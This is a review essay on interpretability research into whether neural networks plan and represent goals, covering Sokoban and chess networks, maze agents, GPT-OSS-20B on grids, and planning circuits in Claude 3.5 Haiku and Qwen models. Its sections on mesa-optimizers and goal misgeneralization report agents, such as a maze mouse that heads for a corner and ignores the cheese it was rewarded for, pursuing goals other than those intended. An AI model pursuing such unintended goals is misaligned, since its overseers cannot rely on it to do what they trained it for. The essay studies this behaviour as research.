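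The account also explains why the unmodified network solves the dead-end level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. Activation fades as a path gets longer, so the plan can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger kernels should carry it further, so they multiplied the weights that maintain and update the maps by a constant. The agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved the level at 40 × 40. The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop. The researchers also had to replace the network's output stage, which only fits 10 × 10 boards, with a small probe that chooses the next action. Even so, this result would be hard to explain if the network had stored solutions for familiar boards.

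### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that optimises for a goal. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, partly because the goal such a system learns might differ from the one its training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that mesa-optimizers exist among agents. Its maps hold the plans, and its kernels act as a partial model of the game. The researchers regard the strength of activation in the path channels as a learned value function, meaning a score for how good each push is.

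Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define optimisation as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion, in their ICLR 2026 slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The network holds competing pieces of a plan and drops those with weaker activation. Whether this amounts to picking the best plan depends on what activation strength measures.

The Sokoban network seems to choose whichever route connects first, and it doesn't measure reward. In one experiment, researchers started the network off with two unfinished routes from a box to a target, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although each extra step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. In normal play,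 the shorter route usually connects first because paths grow one square at a time.

Taking the first route that connects, without comparing the lengths of finished routes, is compatible with planning, since breadth-first search does the same and finds the shortest path. But it makes "value function" a generous description, and the slides use only the phrase "sort of a value function". The finding about winner-takes-all choice partly answers the doubt about search raised in the 2024 study, because it shows that the network holds alternatives side by side and that one suppresses the other. It doesn't show that the network estimates the reward each complete plan would bring.

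Like the tree-climbing transformer, the network does not have to hold its goal internally, because the targets are visible in every image. Training taught it to start plans from target squares, and that rule is built into the kernels that read the image. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's preferences differ from the training reward only in ignoring path length, a difference they call benign. The network is therefore a good example of learned planning, although it poorly illustrates the danger that made people worry about mesa-optimizers.

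It is uncertain how far the account generalises. The researchers analysed one network closely and used an automatic labelling method to check four others, trained from different random starting points. On the first network, this method had recovered the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. All four of the other networks had path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. But all five networks share one architecture, in which each layer passes information between neighbouring squares, and this may favour growing paths square by square. A transformer might learn a different method. The 2024 study did find a causal plan representation in another type of convolutional network, but that is little evidence of how the network built the plan.

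The explanation of the main network also has gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Since every update follows a local rule, one might ask whether such rules can together produce planning.

### Later moves in a chess network

Chess has no target square for a network to start from. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied the part of the network that assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It was trained to imitate the results of searches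 by an earlier version, so a compiled policy would be an obvious explanation for its strength.

This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each square. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should store important information at the h4 position before it chooses the knight move.

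Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because many puzzles have solutions that a player can guess. For each remaining puzzle, they made a second board with a small change, such as an extra piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then inserted activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original board, one square at a time.

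The changed square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's destination in the middle layers, and the first move's destination in the late layers. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

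One attention head, L12H12, appears to connect the two moves. It often moves information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Jenner and colleagues set this connection to zero and left about 1.5 million other attention values unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

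Other heads follow how a piece moves. Some attend along a rook's lines and others to the squares a knight can reach. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from moving information out of the square where the rook would land. In puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. This suggests that the network works out what the piece could do after that move.

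Finally, they trained a probe to predict the square of the third move, given the square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The 92% figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it is weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

### A later move without a chain from a goal

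Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", which is not the same as reasoning backward from a goal, because a forward search also has to use what it finds about later moves to choose the first. In the Sokoban network, one can watch a path grow from the target, but nobody has shown that Leela works backward from a checkmate to the moves that lead to it. The evidence fits a network that evaluates the consequences of a promising third move and uses the result to choose the first, though Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how it does this.

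The opponent's reply comes between the first move and the third, yet patching its square had little effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles, or that removing the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similarly little effect for the second and fourth moves, although probes could decode information about them.

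Cruz extended the analysis to longer lines. The fifth move also affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, while the seventh seemed close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. L12H12 carried information from these later moves too, but its importance depended on where the moves landed. It was important when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move went elsewhere, and much less important when all three moves landed on different squares. Such captures are common in Jenner and colleagues' puzzles because their selection favoured sacrifices. The first two moves share a square in 83% of the puzzles they kept, against 47% of the original set.

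Cruz also found signs that the network weighs alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. In 609 puzzles, Leela was split about evenly between two lines of play. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely. One would expect this if the network chooses a first move partly by what it leads to.

Even so, Cruz concedes that the results can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The square where a rook will give mate in two turns already stands out, because an open line leads to it and a king is nearby. A rule that recognises the whole pattern could depend on the same square. The results across several move lengths and two competing lines make a single rule of this kind less plausible, but they don't rule out a large collection of them. Researchers can't test this by changing the goal, as they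 could by moving a target in Sokoban, because the aim of chess is the same in every game.

### When the look-ahead is right and the move is wrong

Look-ahead can also affect a decision without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would output if its computation stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, the move read from a middle layer was the winning one, but the final output was a different move. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected using much the same filters. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

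They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square was still important, L12H12 still carried information from it to the first move, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, removing the single connection in L12H12 cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the look-ahead was raising that move's probability, but not enough for the network to choose it.

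A preference for safe play seems to have outweighed look-ahead. The winning move began or led to a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of puzzles, the same change also led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had got right before. The change therefore does more than uncover answers the network had already found, and exactly how caution overrides look-ahead remains unknown.

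The training objective didn't require this caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average. The network's preference for safe moves probably comes from ordinary positions, where such moves are usually good. Showing that later steps are represented and influence the decision is therefore not enough to predict a system's behavior from its circuits. One also has to know what else contributes to the decision, and how strongly.

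In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the layers of a newer Leela network into thousands of simpler features and traced which ones supported each candidate move. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The features supporting the queen move included the bishop's control of h7 and the defensive reach of an enemy rook. Lin and colleagues attribute the move's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defensive concerns around White's pawn on g2. This resembles the caution Sandmann and colleagues found, although it is a single position in a different network, and finding a mate in one doesn't require working through a chain of moves.

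## Goal representations in maze and grid-world agents

In a maze, unlike in chess, a researcher can move the goal and see whether the agent follows it. Langosco and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using agents for several simple games, including CoinRun and a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put it elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

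Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then examined the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They believe they were the first to locate a goal representation in a trained network of this kind.

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the mouse. For version *n*, they put the cheese on a random free square in the top-right *n* × *n* squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied version 5, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner, and the mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

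Mini and colleagues ran the network on new mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere. They kept 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In others it went to the corner, and in some mazes it reached neither.

### Why training didn't settle the goal

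In the training mazes, a mouse that headed for the corner was nearly always also heading for the cheese. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain mathematically why this is a problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a maze "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal (here, the corner) can do badly at the right one (the cheese).

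Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one training maze in 1,000 is distinguishing. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in that maze and nothing in the other 999, so its average score is within 0.001 of the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best score, it may produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it makes no assumptions about which goals a network learns more easily.

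Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training mazes by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent in a given maze:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *V* is the expected score of agent *π* in maze *θ*. If an adversary keeps choosing the mazes with the highest regret, an agent that goes to the corner will keep meeting mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within *ε* of the optimum under this kind of training is also within *ε* of the best possible score after deployment. The proof assumes that the adversary can generate the relevant mazes and that the reward is still correct in them. In their experiments, current methods based on this idea reduced goal misgeneralization but didn't eliminate it.

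The cheese network's training also favored learning both goals to some degree. Heading up and to the right would have helped the mouse early in an episode. The cheese could lie on any of up to 25 squares in that part of the maze, so approaching it would have helped near the end.

### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that track its position.

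They then tested what the 11 channels do by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels affect the mouse only by representing the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved to that position. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed, compared with 11% when they matched.

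One wouldn't expect the 40% to be near 100%, because the mouse would often make the same turn to reach the cheese's new position as its old one, and it sometimes ignores real cheese too. The 11% is more of a problem for the hypothesis, because it means the channels also carry some information about the rest of the maze.

A further test covered every free square in 30 mazes, not just the decision squares, and included 11 randomly chosen other channels as a control. The average change in the action probabilities was:

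| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But the effect was small, and Mini and colleagues say the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely right.

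### Retargeting the mouse

If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, writing a false position into them should redirect the mouse. Without retraining the network, Mini and colleagues changed only one of 32,768 activations, setting it to a large positive value in one of these channels, number 55. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze.

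To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese and targeted every square of a maze in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the correct steps:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where *t* is the number of steps to the target and *π(aᵢ | sᵢ)* is the probability of taking the correct step *aᵢ* from square *sᵢ*. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are lower than they may sound. On a route of ten steps, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse would walk the whole route without a wrong step only 1.3% of the time, and a score of 0.695 raises this to 2.6%.

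The edits worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. They also made the mouse more likely to reach squares further away, but often not by enough to get it there reliably. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

Mini and colleagues also recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese and took the difference, which they call the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests the vector depends on the cheese's position, not the layout of the walls.

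The network therefore has a causal goal representation. However, subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as removing the cheese from the network's input, so the edits seem to change where the network represents the cheese but not its tendency to go there. A researcher could get much the same result by changing the input, as with the tree-climbing transformer, whose prompt names the goal.

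The corner would be a more interesting goal to find, because nobody intended it as a goal and no object in the image marks it. Mini and colleagues computed a second vector by comparing each maze with a modified version in which the mouse could get closer to the extreme top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. The evidence that the network represents the corner as a goal is therefore weaker than the evidence that it represents the cheese as one.

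### A visual trigger or a route back from the cheese

Whether the mouse went for the cheese depended partly on the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distances from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line and along the corridors. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

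The second distance bears on whether the network reasons back from the cheese. In two mazes, the cheese could be 13 steps from the decision square but only three squares away in a straight line in one, because the corridor doubles back, and nine in the other. An agent that traced the route back from the cheese would count 13 steps in both mazes, and only the number of steps affects how long the reward takes to arrive. Yet even after Mini and colleagues controlled for route length, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. They conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the goal. If so, the mouse is responding to a cue more than comparing routes.

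This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Straight-line distance and route length from the decision square to the cheese usually rise and fall together (correlation 0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving straight-line distance out of the regression lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and leaving out route length lowers it by 0.5. In a regression with six distances instead of three, the coefficient for straight-line distance has the opposite sign, which would mean the mouse is more likely to go to cheese that is further away. Across 13 versions of the mouse, a longer route always predicted a lower chance of going to the cheese, but a longer straight-line distance did so in only nine.

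Mini and colleagues are strongly confident that route length affects the decision and more cautious about straight-line distance. If the network traced the route, route length should affect the decision, but a simpler cue, such as the number of walls in between, might produce the same effect.

Even a clear visual trigger would explain only how the network chooses between the cheese and the corner. After choosing the cheese, the mouse still has to find a route through a maze it has never seen, and going straight towards the cheese would soon lead it into a wall. A convolutional network could find the route by spreading a signal outwards from the cheese along the corridors, which would be backward chaining. It could also block off dead ends one square at a time until only the route remained. This second method would still compute the route at the time of acting, but it would not work backward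 from the goal.

A researcher would have to look for representations of the squares along the route to tell these methods apart, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's path channels. Mini and colleagues studied where the mouse's network represents the cheese's position, but not how the rest of the network uses that position to choose a move. The mouse has a causal goal representation, but there is no evidence so far that it reasons backward.

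### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to solve mazes and found that a linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the residual stream at a single token. A 7 × 7 maze has 84 pairs of neighbouring squares, each either connected or separated by a wall, so reconstructing a maze of that size would mean decoding 84 binary values from one vector.

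A transformer of this kind receives the maze as a list of connections, so the input format doesn't show it as a grid. Ivanitskiy and colleagues nevertheless found spatial structure in the network's token embeddings. They also report evidence that the network represents valid paths.

Spies and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, then tested whether such a network uses its map. They used mazes of up to 7 × 7 squares and sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. If one feature stands for one connection in the maze, a researcher can switch it on and see whether the network's output reflects the new connection. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the map causally influences the transformers' output, and the transformers can also reason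 with more features active at once than occurred in training, which memorizing mazes would not explain.

A planner needs some model of how squares connect, so these results make planning more plausible. But the network could use the same map to search forward from the start, work back from the goal, or build up connections everywhere at once, as in the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found. The evidence about goals also comes from a different network than the evidence about maps. Researchers can redirect the mouse by changing the cheese channels, and can alter which routes are available to a maze transformer by changing a connection in its map. Establishing backward reasoning would require showing how a network combines its goal with its map.

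### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

The mouse acquired a second goal because its training mazes shared one feature. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one can predict such goals from an agent's training history.

Brown and Young trained convolutional networks to reach an object in 8 × 8 mazes. Twelve agents each learned to reach a different object, which was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. The researchers then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which was either red or black, to produce another 96 agents. They put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. These tests added green objects and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

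Since these agents had only ever met one object at a time, training had not directly taught them how to choose between two. Their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Under this formula, an agent that chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time should choose A over C 90% of the time, because the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores.

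Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices on the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object correctly 89.7% of the time, averaged over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distractor object in the maze. The average leaves out pairs in which an agent chose the two objects about equally often.

The preferences depended on which features were easiest to learn. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which fits earlier findings about convolutional networks. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze's walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on red diamonds mainly chose red objects. This bears on Rajcic and Søgaard's question of how specifically to describe a goal, because similar training led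 to goals that fit different descriptions, and the test pairs could be used to distinguish them.

Earlier training also affected later preferences. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. But when the two objects shared a feature, as with red diamonds and then red crosses, the agent came to value red more, and it learned to value crosses much less than it would have without the first stage.

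A simplified version of Brown and Young's model reproduces these effects. Suppose that an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and that training raises both by equal amounts until the object's value reaches 1:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
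| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, red crosses already have a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Only 0.5 remains to learn, so red and cross each gain 0.25. The agent keeps its full preference for diamonds, since nothing in the second stage reduces it. The last row shows that reversing the order gives different values.

In the full model, which Brown and Young call latent policy gradients, training moves a small set of hidden variables *w* from their old values *w*₀ to approximately

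$$w = w_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

The vector *φ* lists the features of the training object, *τ*⁻¹ is the value at which learning stops, and the matrix *S* describes how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The table above shows the case where *τ* is 1 and the agent learns to value all features equally fast, without confusing them.

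With 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, the model correctly predicts the preferred object in 79% to 88% of the clear cases, depending on how one treats episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Its predictions are considerably worse when it uses only the last stage of training, but only slightly worse when it ignores the order of the stages, so the order seems to have only a small effect overall.

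The model resembles the Rescorla-Wagner theory of conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if an old cue already predicts the reward. This resemblance suggests that the evidence for planning is limited. Agents can have consistent preferences that depend systematically on their history just because training has attached values to colours and shapes, and such values might be found in planners and in agents that only react to cues. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the agents represent a goal internally or how they find a route to it. They also trained each agent from only one random starting point, although the many similar training histories partly make up for this.

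### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text grid, with one token for each square, and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. The model wrote its reasoning before each move. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops.

The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It was always right when there were no walls, but its accuracy fell to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so a simple preference for one direction or one part of the grid can't explain its success.

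In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed the useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

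Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained that keys open doors and stressed that the agent must get the key first. Either way, the key affected the model's choices even though it did not lead to the goal. Showing that a system can carry out a subgoal when it needs to, such as fetching a key for a door, therefore does not show that it pursues the subgoal because of the goal.

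#### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues looked for an internal map in the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. Applying the probe to every square produced a decoded map.

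A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It found the goal's square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. When restricted to a single square, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. It was much less reliable at identifying walls, so a planner couldn't find a route around them using only the map decoded by the probe, although the model can still use the grid in its prompt while it reasons.

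A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11 × 11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The design of the probe could also explain this result. A linear probe's score is the sum of a term from the activations and a term from the coordinates, so moving one square to the right changes the score by the same amount in every grid. The probe therefore could not identify a goal that is in the middle of one grid and near the edge of another, however the model encoded its position.

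The researchers then compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers argue that many errors therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but some of these matches would occur by chance, since shifting the goal by a square or two can make a different move optimal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps slightly less well than the real grids.

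They then tried to decode the next ten moves, taking two precautions to reduce the risk that the probe would compute the route itself. The probe had to predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use earlier predictions to make later ones. They also compared probes of different sizes. If the probes had been solving the mazes, the largest should have done best, but a two-layer probe generally outperformed a four-layer one.

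The two-layer probe's accuracy depended on whether it read the activations before or after the model had reasoned:

| Moves that must all be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The probe was better at predicting up to four moves when it used activations from after reasoning, but activations from before reasoning worked better for five or more moves. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move.

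The longer predictions are well above random guessing, but that is an easy baseline to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. Someone who knew roughly where the goal lay could predict several moves by repeating the first. An accuracy of 7.3% for five moves could therefore come from either a rough sense of direction or a planned route. The improvement for the next move is also less surprising given that the model has usually chosen a move in its written reasoning by then.

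#### Reading a goal without being able to change it

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by patching in activations from grids in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else, so that a different move was optimal. They patched both the positions they had probed and the tokens of the grid. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts.

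Patching all the layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. Patching the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and patching the token before the answer may only replace a finished decision, so neither result shows that the model uses the map or the moves that the probes decoded. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information may be spread over many layers, and they leave the causal question open. In GPT-OSS-20B, probes could read the goal's approximate position and some of the next moves, but no edit to a single layer changed what the model did, whereas in the cheese network one edited activation could redirect the mouse although nobody had decoded its route.

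## Language models that write towards an intended word or answer

Arghal and colleagues could read parts of a route from a language model's activations, but no edit to a single layer changed its moves. Edits have worked better on ordinary text. In several language models, researchers have found activity that represents a word the model has yet to write, and changing that activity also changed the words leading up to that point. Unlike the goal leaf in the tree puzzle, the word isn't named in the prompt, so the model has to choose it based on the rhyme or the meaning.

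### Feature circuits

Much of the evidence comes from feature circuits. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates one of the model's multilayer perceptrons with a much larger number of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. If **h** is the vector that enters the perceptron, the transcoder computes

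$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

and each number in **z** is the activation of one feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers the later ones and the score of the next token. After they discard the weakest connections and group similar features, they have a graph of how the model may have reached its output.

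Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a version with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly.

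The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers had to check it on the model itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This confirms that the intermediate step affects the answer, but the chain runs forward from Dallas, not backward from a goal.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated these word features, which later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the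 end.

The same features also affected the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write towards "habit" instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), which builds its own test for planning around this example, gives the new ending as "a powerful habit". The line can call hunger a habit directly, so it no longer needs a comparison.

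The researchers could also make the model aim for a word that doesn't rhyme. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at one position at a time, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how well the rest of the line leads up to the word. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads up to the word well. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where many other adjectives would have fitted better. One example they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare",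 so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. The transcoder may have missed the features in the others, or the model may not always plan.

### Planning "an accountant"

The "rabbit" features seem to meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, since they cause the later word and a context that suits it, but the evidence comes from a handful of poems and a model whose weights are private. To see how common such planning is, the two researchers turned to five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and gave them tasks in which a short word has to agree with a later one:

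| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| is/are | A story in which 4 of 5 dogs leave, ending in "Now there" | is | 1 |
| el/la | A description in Spanish of a sea animal with eight tentacles | el | pulpo (octopus) |

Of the 458 descriptions in the first task, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. On the second task, models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct, while smaller ones mostly failed to. The small models could do the subtraction but had no way to use the result before writing it. They gave the right number even after the wrong verb,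 as in "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model's circuit for the accountant example, the steps at the word "is" are:

1. The description activates features for accounting and accountants.
2. These activate features that promote tokens beginning with "acc".
3. These in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

The accountant features seem to represent the word in any context, so they aren't specific to planning. The model uses them here to pick the article.

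To test the circuit, Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero on examples the models had got right, which made "an" less likely when it was the correct article. On examples the models had got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve performance.

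A further test implies that most of the effect of these edits passes through other features, such as those for "an". The researchers wanted to check whether the vector for "accountant" merely happens to point partly in the direction that raises the score of "an". With this overlap, the model could choose correctly from only a general tendency to write an article, without any step from the noun to its article. They repeated the edits while holding all the other features at their original values, so that the accountant features could act on the output only directly. Setting the accountant features to zero then did less harm, and multiplying them made things worse about as often as better.

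One could also object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the model also plans.

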